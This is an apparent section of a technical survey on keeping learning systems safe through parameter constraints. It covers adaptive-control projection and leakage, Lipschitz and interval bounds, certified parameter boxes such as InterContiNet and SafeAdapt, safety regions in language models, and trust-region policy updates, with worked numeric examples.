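The correction must depend on the update rule as well as the region. When parameters adapt at different speeds and the boundary is slanted, removing the part of the update perpendicular to the boundary can violate the inequality, because V measures parameter errors relative to Γ. The formula above avoids this by subtracting along Γ∇f instead of ∇f.

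Projection also stops the drift. With limits of 4 and 5 and a crosswind of 0.1, the car's gain rises towards 5 and the offset settles at 2.5 centimetres. The gain stays far below 26.2, where the steering delay would make the loop unstable. If the ideal gain is outside the inner region, however, the inequality may fail. With a = 6, for example, no gain up to 5 can keep the car in its lane.

### Unsafe gains in an admissible set

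The first premise of the earlier argument for limiting parameters was that every member of the admissible set is acceptable. This is false for the sets that Hussain and colleagues use. They run from a negative limit to a positive limit of the same size, so they always contain k = 0, which leaves the car without steering. With a = 1, a car whose gain stays at 0 moves away from the centre exponentially. At k = −5 the controller steers the wrong way, and a car that starts 1 metre from the centre would be about 400 metres away after one second.

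If the gain adapts, the same car recovers even from k = −5, but first it swings out to 6.1 metres. A large x makes k rise quickly, and once k passes 1 the car turns back. The proof guarantees that x stays bounded and returns to zero, but not that the car stays in its lane. Faster adaptation reduces the swing, to about 1.2 metres with γ = 100.

The guarantee therefore depends on both the admissible set and the update rule. If a fault stopped adaptation while k was 0, the car would leave the road even though the gain was still in the admissible set. The guarantee also stops holding when training ends and a model's weights are fixed, unless the final weights are safe.

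### Boundedness despite unmodelled dynamics

Hussain and colleagues extend the guarantee to plants with neglected dynamics, such as those in the Rohrs example. They consider a first-order plant with an unknown parameter a, whose absolute value is at most ā, and a target that follows dx_m/dt = a_m x_m + r, where a_m is negative and r is any bounded reference signal. The neglected dynamics sit between the controller and the plant and must themselves be stable. The limits on the gain must satisfy two conditions.

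The inner limit must exceed ā + |a_m|, so that the ideal gain is in the inner region for every possible a. The loop must also be stable for every possible a when the gain is frozen at the positive outer limit. Finally, a strip just inside that limit must be thin enough that the loop remains stable while the gain varies within it. Under these conditions, all signals provably stay bounded from any starting state and any starting gain in the set.

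The loop has to be stable only for gains in the strip near one edge. To see why, suppose the error e grows larger in magnitude than the target ever gets. Then x and e have the same sign, so ex is positive and the gain rises. The gain rises at a rate that grows with the square of the error, while the error grows at most roughly in proportion to its own size. Once the error is large enough, the gain therefore reaches the strip before the error grows much further. There the loop is stable, which keeps the error bounded. The gain can leave the strip only when ex is no longer positive, and that requires the error to be no larger in magnitude than the target's largest value.

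For the car with the delayed steering, suppose a is between −2 and 2 and a_m is −1. The outer limit can then be anything from just above 3 to about 22.6, so limits of 4 and 5 qualify. This range narrows as the designer knows less about a. If a could be as large as 8, no limit would qualify, because the steering is too slow to stabilize such a plant at any gain.

Hussain and colleagues note that the neglected dynamics in the Rohrs example satisfy the stability conditions for a suitable outer limit. However, their controller adapts only one gain, and boundedness is a weak property. For the car with a = 1, γ = 1, limits of 4 and 5 and a target that never exceeds 1, the error bound in their proof is more than 160. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that x stays within 1 metre.

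### Two update rules on the same set

An example by Miller (2017), in *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited*, shows more directly how much depends on the update rule. It compares two rules that use the same admissible set. The plant runs in discrete steps,

next y = py + bu,

and the designer knows only that p and b both lie between 1 and 2. The controller estimates p and b and chooses the u that would make the next y zero if the estimates were right. Suppose the true values are p = 2 and b = 1, but the estimates start at 1 and 2. The controller then applies u = −0.5y, and y is multiplied by 1.5 at each step. The estimates are admissible, yet the loop they produce is unstable.

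The original rule, from the early days of adaptive control, replaces the estimates with the nearest pair of values that would have predicted the latest measurement exactly. Confusingly, this rule is also called the "projection algorithm". A separate projection then moves the estimates back into the admissible set if they leave it. Here the first update moves the estimates from (1, 2) to (2.2, 1.4), and the second projection clips them to (2, 1.4). The multiplier falls from 1.5 to 0.57 after one step, however small y is. If y starts at 0.01, it peaks at 0.015 and soon approaches zero.

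The original rule divides by the squared size of the signals, which can cause numerical problems when they are close to zero, so most later designs add a constant to the divisor. With a constant of 1, the updates become tiny when y is small. In the same example, y then grows from 0.01 to 0.69 over twelve steps before the estimates improve enough to bring it down. If y starts smaller, it grows for longer and peaks at a larger multiple of its starting value.

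Miller uses this example to show that the modified rule cannot be exponentially stable. Exponential stability means that the size of the state after t steps is at most cλᵗ times its initial size, with λ below 1 and the same constant c for every starting point. Miller proves that the original rule is exponentially stable for plants of any known order, provided the admissible set is convex, closed and bounded, and a controller could stabilize every plant in it if the plant's parameters were known.

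The proof also bounds the effect of noise, because the influence of each past disturbance fades exponentially. Miller uses this to show that the controller tolerates parameters that change slowly with occasional jumps, and a limited amount of unmodelled dynamics. These results don't require persistent excitation. The guarantee is much stronger than boundedness, but the theorem only establishes that c exists, and a large c would still allow a large initial swing.

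Numerical trouble need not rule out the original rule, because Miller also analyses a version that skips an update when the prediction error is larger than any admissible plant could produce without a disturbance. Such an error comes mostly from the disturbance and contains little information about the plant. This version keeps the exponential guarantee and limits the size of every update.

### Dead zones, leakage and stopping

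Projection was one of several remedies researchers developed for drift. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the general approach as subtracting a correction term from the update rule, and they compare it to regularization in machine learning, which penalizes large weights.

A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is below a threshold. Sigma-modification adds a leakage term that pulls the gain toward zero, so the rule for the car becomes dk/dt = γx² − σk, where σ is a small positive number. The table compares these rules for the car without steering delay, again with a = 1 and γ = 1, starting from x = 1 and k = 0. Each cell gives the values that x and k settle to.

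| Rule | No crosswind | Crosswind of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original update | x = 0, k = 2.4 | x keeps shrinking, k grows without limit |
| Projection with limits of 4 and 5 | x = 0, k = 2.4 | x = 0.025, k = 5 |
| Dead zone with a threshold of 0.05 | x = 0, k = 2.4 | x = 0.05, k = 3 |
| Sigma-modification with σ = 0.01 | x = 0.1, k = 1 | x = 0.13, k = 1.8 |

The dead zone works well here because its threshold suits the crosswind. In a stronger wind, the gain must rise further to bring the offset below 0.05. With the steering delay, a crosswind above about 1.3 would push the gain past 26.2 before adaptation stopped. Projection keeps the gain below 5 in any wind, but the designer must know what range contains a suitable gain.

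Sigma-modification requires neither a known range for the gain nor a known disturbance, but it can make the car swing away from the centre even when there is no disturbance. After the car has returned to the centre, x² is nearly zero and the leak slowly lowers the gain. Once the gain falls below 1, the loop is unstable and x grows. In the exact equations, the car stays near the centre for about 200 seconds and then swings out to about 0.7 metres. The swing raises the gain again and the cycle repeats, with smaller swings each time, until x settles at 0.1.

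Long quiet periods followed by sudden large errors are called bursting, which can also occur without a leak. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain an example published by Anderson in 1985, in which a controller with two adjustable gains holds a first-order plant at a constant value. While the output is steady, the data contain little information about the right gains, so disturbances can make the gains drift. Eventually one gain reaches a value at which the closed loop multiplies deviations by −1 at each step, and the output oscillates. The oscillation provides informative data, the gains readjust, and the output becomes quiet until the next burst.

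Persistent excitation prevents this by keeping the data informative. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that, for a class of systems, all signals stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. The update rule then needs no change, but the reference signal must keep the system moving, which is a problem if the goal is to keep it still.

Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, propose to stop adapting the controller once the vibration has been weak for long enough. An ordinary dead zone suits this task poorly because it reacts to the momentary error, and a vibrating object passes through zero twice in every cycle. They instead use the root-mean-square displacement over recent measurements. The controller's parameters freeze when this value falls below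 a threshold, and adaptation can resume if the vibration becomes stronger again.

Paredes Salazar and Goel tested the method on an aluminium beam half a metre long, clamped at one end. One shaker made the beam vibrate at 20 cycles per second while the controller drove a second shaker to cancel the motion. The controller adapted 30 coefficients 200 times per second, and its average covered about ten measurements, or one cycle of the vibration. Without the stopping rule, the controller first suppressed the vibration, but then its parameters drifted and its performance deteriorated. With the rule, the parameters did not drift and the vibration stayed weak. A simulation gave the same result, although they had designed it to make drift likely.

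They prefer stopping adaptation to projecting the parameters, partly because suitable parameter bounds can be hard to determine in practice. They leave a proof of boundedness to future work, and their method, like a dead zone, depends on a well-chosen threshold. If a disturbance keeps the vibration above the threshold, adaptation never stops and the parameters can still drift.

### Limits of the theory for neural networks

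The cancellation in the Lyapunov argument works because the unknown gain enters the error equation linearly, multiplied by a measured signal. A neural network's output is linear in the weights of its last layer but not in those of earlier layers. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, many adaptive controllers with multilayer networks therefore adjust only the last layer. Few also adapt the earlier layers, because convergence is then very difficult to prove.

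Projection can still keep every weight of such a network within limits, since this requires no knowledge of the plant. But without a Lyapunov argument that covers the hidden layers, there is no longer a proof that the update rule leads away from unsafe weights. Safety is then guaranteed only if every network within the limits is safe.

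## Parameter regions with a proved bound on behaviour

A proof that every network in an admissible set is safe must cover infinitely many networks at once. Some methods cap the size of the weights, which limits how much a change in input can change any network's output. Others start from a network that behaves well and compute the range of outputs that nearby weights could produce.

### Limits on norms and sensitivity

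A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. The smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, this constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a ReLU, it is 1. A whole network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. If training keeps the spectral norm of every weight matrix at or below 1, every ReLU network it can reach is 1-Lipschitz, whatever the training data.

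Suppose a policy scores each action and takes the one with the highest score. Dividing the difference between the two highest scores by L√2 gives a certified radius. Changing the input by a Euclidean distance smaller than this radius cannot alter the chosen action. If the two highest scores are 3 and 1 and L = 1, the radius is 2/1.414, or about 1.41.

A certified action may still be unacceptable. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct, so a network that is confidently wrong stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Norm limits cannot exclude such networks. Reversing the sign of every weight and bias in the last layer leaves all the norms unchanged but makes the policy take the action it previously scored lowest. A network that ignores its input and always picks the same harmful action has a Lipschitz constant of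 0, the lowest possible.

A proof of acceptability therefore needs a known good behaviour to start from and a bound on how much a change in the weights can alter it. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, note that sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs are linked, because the effect of an early layer's weights on the output depends on how strongly the later layers react to their inputs. In the network w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), for example, moving w₁ by one unit changes the output at x = 1 by up to w₂. A cap on both weights limits this effect and rules out the very sensitive version in which one weight is 100 and the other is 0.01.

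### Transformers with an enforced limit

Standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies parts of its input by other parts, so its sensitivity grows with the magnitude of the input. Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of its input, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that its sensitivity grows without bound as that standard deviation approaches zero.

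If an attention layer's inputs and weights stay within fixed limits, there is a finite bound on how much its outputs can change when its weights change, but the bound can be very large. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) proves that if no weight in the layer moves by more than ε, no output moves by more than 3HA³BN³ε. H is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), N is the length of each input vector, and A and B limit the size of the inputs and weights. With 12 heads, vectors of length 768 and both limits at 1, the factor multiplying ε is about 16 billion.

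Newhouse and colleagues changed the architecture to allow a smaller bound. They removed layer normalization, rescaled the attention scores, and replaced the sum of each layer's input and output with a weighted average. They also limited the norm of each weight matrix after every training step.

One of their methods for enforcing the limit lowers only the largest stretching factor of a matrix, so several others can grow past the limit in the same step. By contrast, ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, enforces a hard limit if the updates have bounded size. If each step multiplies the norm by 1 − λη and then adds at most η, a norm that starts below 1/λ can never exceed it.

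The models had 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens that a model predicted correctly.

| Norm limit per matrix | Proved Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest internal signal observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

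The last model matched the standard one after training on four times as many tokens, but its bound is too loose to be useful as a certificate. When one score leads another by 10, the bound guarantees that the order holds for input changes of up to only about 10⁻²⁶³. The small internal signals suggest the model operates far from this worst case, but they were measured on one batch of text and prove nothing about other inputs.

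Tighter bounds are possible on smaller problems. Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2, and it predicted 60% of tokens correctly. They also compared two simple image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate but had bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when an attacker altered the images.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with one to two billion parameters, so the number of parameters is not the main obstacle. These classifiers raised certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, by up to 8 percentage points over earlier models of this kind. Their design mixes information between parts of an image by shifting it, which cannot increase distances. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those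 of convolutional image networks. *BlockCert* (2025), which extracts and checks parts of language models, has to assume that real transformer blocks are 1-Lipschitz.

Developers also limit norms for reasons unrelated to safety. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) rescales the attention and feed-forward matrices to a fixed norm after each step of language-model training. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) builds on conditions for the spectral norms of weights and updates that keep internal signals at a steady scale. These hard constraints on parameters do not determine a network's behaviour, because a network and its sign-reversed counterpart both satisfy them.

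### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation takes the range allowed for each weight and computes a range that must contain the network's output. For example, the network w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) with trained weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1 outputs 2 at x = 1. Suppose the specification requires an output of at least 1.5, and each weight may move by up to 0.1 in either direction.

1. The weight w₁ lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and since x = 1, so does w₁x.
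2. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the range stays at 1.9 to 2.1.
3. The weight w₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the output lies between 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 and 1.1 × 2.1 = 2.31.

The lower end is above 1.5, so every network in this box meets the specification at x = 1. If each weight may move by up to 0.3 instead, the lower end is 0.7 × 1.7 = 1.19 and the proof fails. If both weights have the same half-width, the largest that passes is about 0.177.

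In this example, the box with half-widths of 0.3 does contain a network that violates the floor, with weights 1.7 and 0.7. In larger networks, the proof can also fail when every network in the box is acceptable, because interval arithmetic ignores that two signals may depend on the same weight. Suppose two units both copy a signal that lies between 1.7 and 2.3, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. The computed range always contains the true range, so a proof that succeeds is valid.

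For a classifier, the worst case combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still has the highest score, every network in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of examples that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum accuracy for every network in the box.

### InterContiNet

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, used such boxes to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Their algorithm, InterContiNet, gives every weight a centre and a radius. It first trains the centres in the usual way, then fixes them and shrinks the radii from large starting values until the guaranteed accuracy exceeds a chosen fraction of the accuracy the network has reached.

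For the next task, the whole new interval must lie inside the old one. The algorithm expresses each new centre as the old centre plus the old radius times a number between −1 and 1, so no update can move it outside the old box. Because each box lies inside the previous one, the guarantee for the first task holds through all later tasks.

In one run on images of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. A threshold of 95% then guarantees at least 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%, accuracy on that task for the rest of training. With a threshold of 5%, the network still kept more than 90% accuracy, far above the guarantee, so the result came mostly from how training happened to move within the box.

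Wołczyk and colleagues also trained networks on five pairs of handwritten digits, one pair after another. The table gives the average accuracy over all five pairs at the end of training. Elastic weight consolidation is the spring-like penalty that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced for weight changes.

| Method | Network told which pair it sees | Same two labels for every pair | All ten digits as labels |
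|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 64.6% | 19.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |
| Training on all pairs together | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

The hard constraint did at least as well as the soft penalty in all three settings, but in the last it did far worse than a network trained on all the digits together. The first setting is also easier for the method because each pair has its own output layer, which training on later pairs does not change.

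The guarantee covers only the training examples, so performance on new examples can be worse. It also excludes batch normalization, a common component that adjusts to running statistics of the data, because nobody can bound those statistics in advance. A long series of tasks could shrink the box of allowed parameter values until learning stops, although the network was still learning at the end of a 20-task test.

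### Searching for the largest safe box

InterContiNet accepts the first box that meets its threshold. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead search for a box as large as possible. They call a connected set of parameter values a locally invariant domain if it contains the current values and every member keeps the expected value of some score, such as the error rate on an old task, at or below a limit δ. The set that contains only the current parameters qualifies but allows no learning, so they look for a large one.

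Finding the largest set of any shape is intractable, so in practice they restrict the search to boxes and use interval bound propagation for the worst case. The search maximizes

size of the box + λ × (δ − worst-case score).

It alternates between two updates. One changes the widths in the direction that increases this total. The other raises λ, the penalty weight on violations, when the worst-case score exceeds δ and lowers it when the score is below δ. This is a primal-dual method, with the widths as the primal variables and λ as the dual variable.

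In the two-weight network, the size of a box is defined as the product of its half-widths. The largest box that keeps the output at or above the floor of 1.5 allows w₁ to move by up to 0.268 and w₂ by up to 0.134, since (2 − 0.268) × (1 − 0.134) = 1.5. This box is 14% larger than the largest one with equal half-widths. If an update proposes the weights (2.5, 0.95), projection clips them to (2.268, 0.95). If it proposes (1.5, 0.5), projection clips them to (1.732, 0.866), and the output is exactly at the floor. The guarantee holds for any training method and any new data because clipping follows every update.

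Accuracy changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use the average probability of the correct class instead during the search. They then check the finished box against true accuracy, so the proof is valid even if a poor search produces a small or useless box.

With several tasks, the method computes a box for each and keeps the weights where all the boxes overlap. For large matrices it uses a faster version of interval arithmetic based on centres and half-widths, which in the first example would give 1.69 to 2.31 instead of 1.71 to 2.31. The bounds take at most about four times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

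The largest box is often not the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the search kept widening the ranges of weights with little influence on the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed almost fixed. The boxes that worked best for the next task appeared early in the search, so the researchers save boxes throughout the search and choose among them based on the next task.

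Data from the next task helps even more. In a test with digits, average accuracy on the second task was 0.20 with an ordinary box. Using a small sample of that task to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze during the search raised it to 0.73. The best result without the sample was 0.39. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

### From a sample to a guarantee

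An accuracy guaranteed on a list of examples may not hold for the population they came from. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary correction for N independent samples and a permitted failure probability β:

√(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the correction is √(3.00/2000), or about 0.039. If interval bound propagation certifies 90% of the samples, every network in the box has an accuracy of at least 86.1% in the population, with 95% confidence. Reducing the correction to 0.01 would take about 15,000 samples.

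One correction covers the whole box because the test counts a sample only if all networks in the box classify it correctly. Training can later produce any of these networks without weakening the guarantee.

The calculation assumes, however, that the box was fixed before the samples were drawn. If the search uses the same samples, it can stretch the box in directions that happen to be harmless for them but not for others. With only one sample, the search could find a huge box in which every network classifies that sample correctly, but this would be almost no evidence of how those networks classify other examples. The final check therefore needs samples that neither training nor the search has used.

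Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the evaluation set should be held out during training, but their continual learning algorithm, as listed, computes the region from the network's training data. The resulting certificate still holds for those examples, but Hoeffding's inequality cannot be used to extend it to the population.

Choosing among several boxes also requires a larger correction. The digit tests were set to run 200 search steps and save a box every 20, which gives ten boxes. For all ten guarantees to hold together with 95% confidence, each must have a failure probability of 0.5%, which raises the correction from 0.039 to 0.051.

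### How much of the network the tests updated

For handwritten digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained all three layers of a small network, two of them convolutional. Their method was competitive with others that store no old data, and its guarantees were less prone to collapse than InterContiNet's.

For colour photographs, they trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task and then updated only a classifier at its end.

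Their experiments with language models have the same structure. Existing models, including ones from OpenAI and Alibaba, converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A single linear layer then classified the text as hateful or not. They trained this layer on one collection of comments, computed a box and retrained the layer on five other collections. The box guaranteed substantial accuracy on the original collection but sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new one.

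These guarantees apply to the linear layer, where interval arithmetic is tightest. They hold only while the language model beneath it stays the same. If the model's provider released a new version that produced different embeddings, the classifier's decisions could change even though the weights stayed in the box.

### SafeAdapt: boxes for policies that act

In reinforcement learning, a guarantee over the states that the old policy visited might not cover the states that the updated policy reaches. Anisimov and colleagues avoid this problem by listing every state in which at least one action is unsafe and requiring a safe choice in each. Because the list is complete, the guarantee needs no correction for sampling.

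Their method labels an action as unsafe by considering only the next step. This ensures safety for all future time only if every state on the list also has a safe action. In that case, a policy that starts in a safe state moves to another safe state, where it can again choose a safe action. A car that can no longer stop before a wall has no safe action, so the method would also have to label the earlier actions that led there as unsafe.

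The search for a box needs a smooth measure of safety, and they use the total probability of the safe actions. With M safe actions in a state, a total above M/(1 + M) proves that the most probable action is safe. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 3/4:

- If the safe actions total more than 0.75, their average exceeds 0.25, so at least one of them has a probability above 0.25.
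- The unsafe action has what remains, which is less than 0.25.
- The most probable action is therefore safe.

Below the threshold, the proof does not apply, and the most probable action may be safe or unsafe. If three safe actions have probabilities of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.23, they total 0.70, but the unsafe action has 0.30 and is the most probable. If they have probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05, they total only 0.65, yet the most probable action is safe. The test therefore rejects some safe policies. It also permits a policy to give the unsafe action nearly 25% probability, so the deployed system must take the most probable action rather than sample. For a whole environment, the method uses the largest M among the listed states, because the threshold rises with M.

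Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds, each with two tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes, which are moved in the second task. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, and the apples are moved in the second task. They trained a policy on the first task and then adapted it to the second in three ways: without any constraint, with elastic weight consolidation, and with SafeAdapt. The table shows averages over ten runs.

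| Environment and policy | First task: listed states with a safe choice | First task: episodes without a violation | First task: reward | Second task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, no constraint | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
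| Poisoned Apple, before adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Poisoned Apple, no constraint | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, elastic weight consolidation | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Frozen Lake gives the stronger evidence. Without a constraint, the agent still chose safe actions in 88% of the listed states, but its mistakes were in states along its path, and only one run in ten avoided the first task's holes. SafeAdapt kept every run safe and learned the second task as well as the unconstrained agent did.

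In Poisoned Apple, all three adapted policies avoided every poisoned apple in the episodes they played. SafeAdapt's advantage applied only to states the agents did not reach. Its reward on the first task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as without a constraint. The specification required the agent to avoid poisoned apples but not to collect good ones, so SafeAdapt preserved the safe behaviour but lost much of the useful behaviour.

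A larger box does not help if it contains no policy that is good at both tasks. On an 8×8 version of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt again prevented all violations on the first task, but its average reward on the second fell to 0.88, while the other two methods still scored 1.00. The guarantee covers only the original holes, so during adaptation the agent can fall into the new ones, which nobody has labelled for the method.

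Unlike a safety filter, SafeAdapt needs no extra software after training.

### Obstacles in large language models

Interval bounds loosen as networks become deeper and wider. Suppose each unit in a layer adds up 1,000 signals with weights of 0.03 or −0.03, and each signal is uncertain by the same small amount. Many of the errors would usually cancel, but interval arithmetic adds them as if they all pushed in the same direction, which multiplies the uncertainty by 1,000 × 0.03 = 30. After five such layers, the factor is about 24 million if all units stay active.

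Unlike a change in the last layer, a change in an early weight passes through all of these layers, so a search for a large box leaves the early weights almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that this can effectively freeze the early layers of a deep network. The proof remains valid, but training can then change little more than the final layers.

Prompts cannot all be listed as SafeAdapt lists states, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. A guarantee can still cover a fixed list of prompts, or the average over a population of prompts that can be sampled. Neither protects against a user who searches for a prompt that is outside the list or rare in the population. Many chat systems also choose tokens by random sampling, so a proof about the most probable token would not cover all of their replies.

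A less demanding approach is to find the weights responsible for a model's safe behaviour and freeze them during later training. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether each of four published methods finds the same weights when given different collections of harmful requests. They measured agreement as the number of components selected with all ten collections, divided by the number selected with at least one.

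Two methods that score individual weights gave values between 0.28 and 0.72 across four models. A method that selects whole neurons gave 0.48 to 0.62, which fell to 0.14 to 0.19 after the researchers removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests. A method based on small add-on matrices gave only 0.01 for one model. They could not reproduce a method that selects whole layers.

Agreement among all ten collections is a strict test. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so agreement near 0.3 still indicates a shared core of weights. But Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably find one stable region responsible for safety.

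Even a stable region would not prove a bound on behaviour, because the remaining weights could still change the output. In the two-weight network, training can still set w₂ to 0 when w₁ is frozen at 2, which changes the output from 2 to 0.

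## Trust regions and the size of a single update

Trust-region methods measure how far an update moves the policy's output probabilities in states the policy has visited. They do not bound the outputs of every network within a box of parameter values. Researchers designed these methods to stop training from lowering the reward, not to keep behaviour acceptable.

### Why old data allow only a short step

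Policy-gradient training uses data from the old policy to estimate which changes would raise the reward. The estimate becomes less accurate as the policy changes, because the new policy reaches situations that the old one rarely reached.

Suppose a policy writes two tokens, each either "a" or "b". It writes "a" with probability p at both positions, and the reward is 1 if the tokens differ and 0 if they match, so the expected reward is 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.2, the expected reward is 0.32, and the first token is usually "b", so "a" is usually the right second token in the data. If training therefore raises p to 0.9, the first token is usually "a", a second "a" is usually wrong, and the expected reward falls to 0.18.

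The advantage of an action is the expected reward after taking it minus the expected reward before the choice, assuming the old policy makes all later choices. After a first "a", for example, the expected reward under the old policy is 0.8. A second "a" therefore has an advantage of −0.8, and a "b" has an advantage of 0.2. The new policy's average advantage at this point is 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.70.

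| Choice | New policy's average advantage | How often the old policy faces it | How often the new policy faces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| Second token after "a" | −0.70 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Second token after "b" | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.84 | −0.14 |

Weighting by the new policy's frequencies gives the true change in reward, from 0.32 to 0.18, while using the old policy's frequencies predicts a reward of 1.16, which is above the maximum of 1.

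### The improvement bound

The agreement between −0.14 and the true change is an instance of the performance-difference identity:

J(new) − J(old) = the expected sum of γᵗA(sₜ, aₜ) along paths of the new policy.

J is a policy's expected total reward, and A(sₜ, aₜ) is the advantage, under the old policy, of the action at step t. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count less when it is below 1, but in the example it is 1.

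To derive the identity, let the value of a state be the expected total reward from following the old policy from there. On average, an action's advantage equals its immediate reward, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. In the sum along a path, every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The sum is therefore the path's total reward, which averages to J(new), minus the value of its starting state, which averages to J(old).

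Training cannot use the identity directly because it has no data from the new policy. Schulman and colleagues' trust region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore maximizes a surrogate that weights the advantages by the old policy's state frequencies. At the old policy, the surrogate has the same value and slope as the true reward, so its error grows with the square of the change in policy. In the two-token example, the error is exactly 2(p − 0.2)².

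Schulman and colleagues prove that

J(new) ≥ J(old) + predicted gain − 4Mγα²/(1 − γ)²,

where M is the largest absolute advantage of any action and α is the largest total variation between the two policies in any state. One of their proofs imagines running the policies side by side:

1. If the total variation is at most α everywhere, the two runs can share their randomness so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α at each step. The chance that they have separated by step t is then at most αt.
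2. In any state, the new policy's average advantage lies between −2αM and 2αM. Separation can therefore change the advantage at step t by at most 4αM.
3. The error at step t is at most the product, 4Mα²t. Discounting and adding these errors gives the penalty, because the sum of tγᵗ over all steps is γ/(1 − γ)².

Language models usually receive one undiscounted reward at the end of a reply. For replies of T tokens and a reward of at most 1, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive a penalty of 2T(T − 1)α² in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. With two tokens the penalty is 4α², so raising p from 0.2 is guaranteed to raise the reward as long as the increase is below 0.3. An increase of 0.15 gives the largest guaranteed gain in reward, 0.09, and the actual gain is 0.135.

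The guaranteed steps are usually much smaller. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, Schulman and colleagues' version of the penalty is 39,600 times the largest KL divergence in any state, so even a divergence of 0.001 nats would require a predicted gain of about 40 to offset the penalty. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and instead limits the average KL divergence over visited states. The theorem does not cover this version, but the reward still tended to rise with each update in tests on simulated robots and Atari games.

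### How the limit relates to parameter distance

A small KL limit is also a limit on the parameters, but one that measures distance by its effect on the outputs. For a small parameter change Δ,

KL(old, new) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

The divergence is zero at Δ = 0 and never negative, so its slope there is zero and the approximation has no linear term. F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of an action sampled from the old policy.

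For the thermostat that switches on with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), F is p(1 − p). At θ = 0, F is 0.25, and the estimated KL divergence from a step of 0.2 in θ is ½ × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.005 nats. At θ = 5, where the heater is almost always on, the same step gives only about 0.0001 nats.

The Fisher matrix also accounts for the symmetries that make ordinary parameter distance misleading. Suppose the network w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) sets the mean of a Gaussian policy with unit variance. With weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and x = 1, raising w₂ by 0.1 moves the mean by 0.1, which gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats between the old and new policies. With weights (100, 0.01), which compute the same function, the same increase in w₂ moves the mean by 10 and gives a KL divergence of 50 nats.

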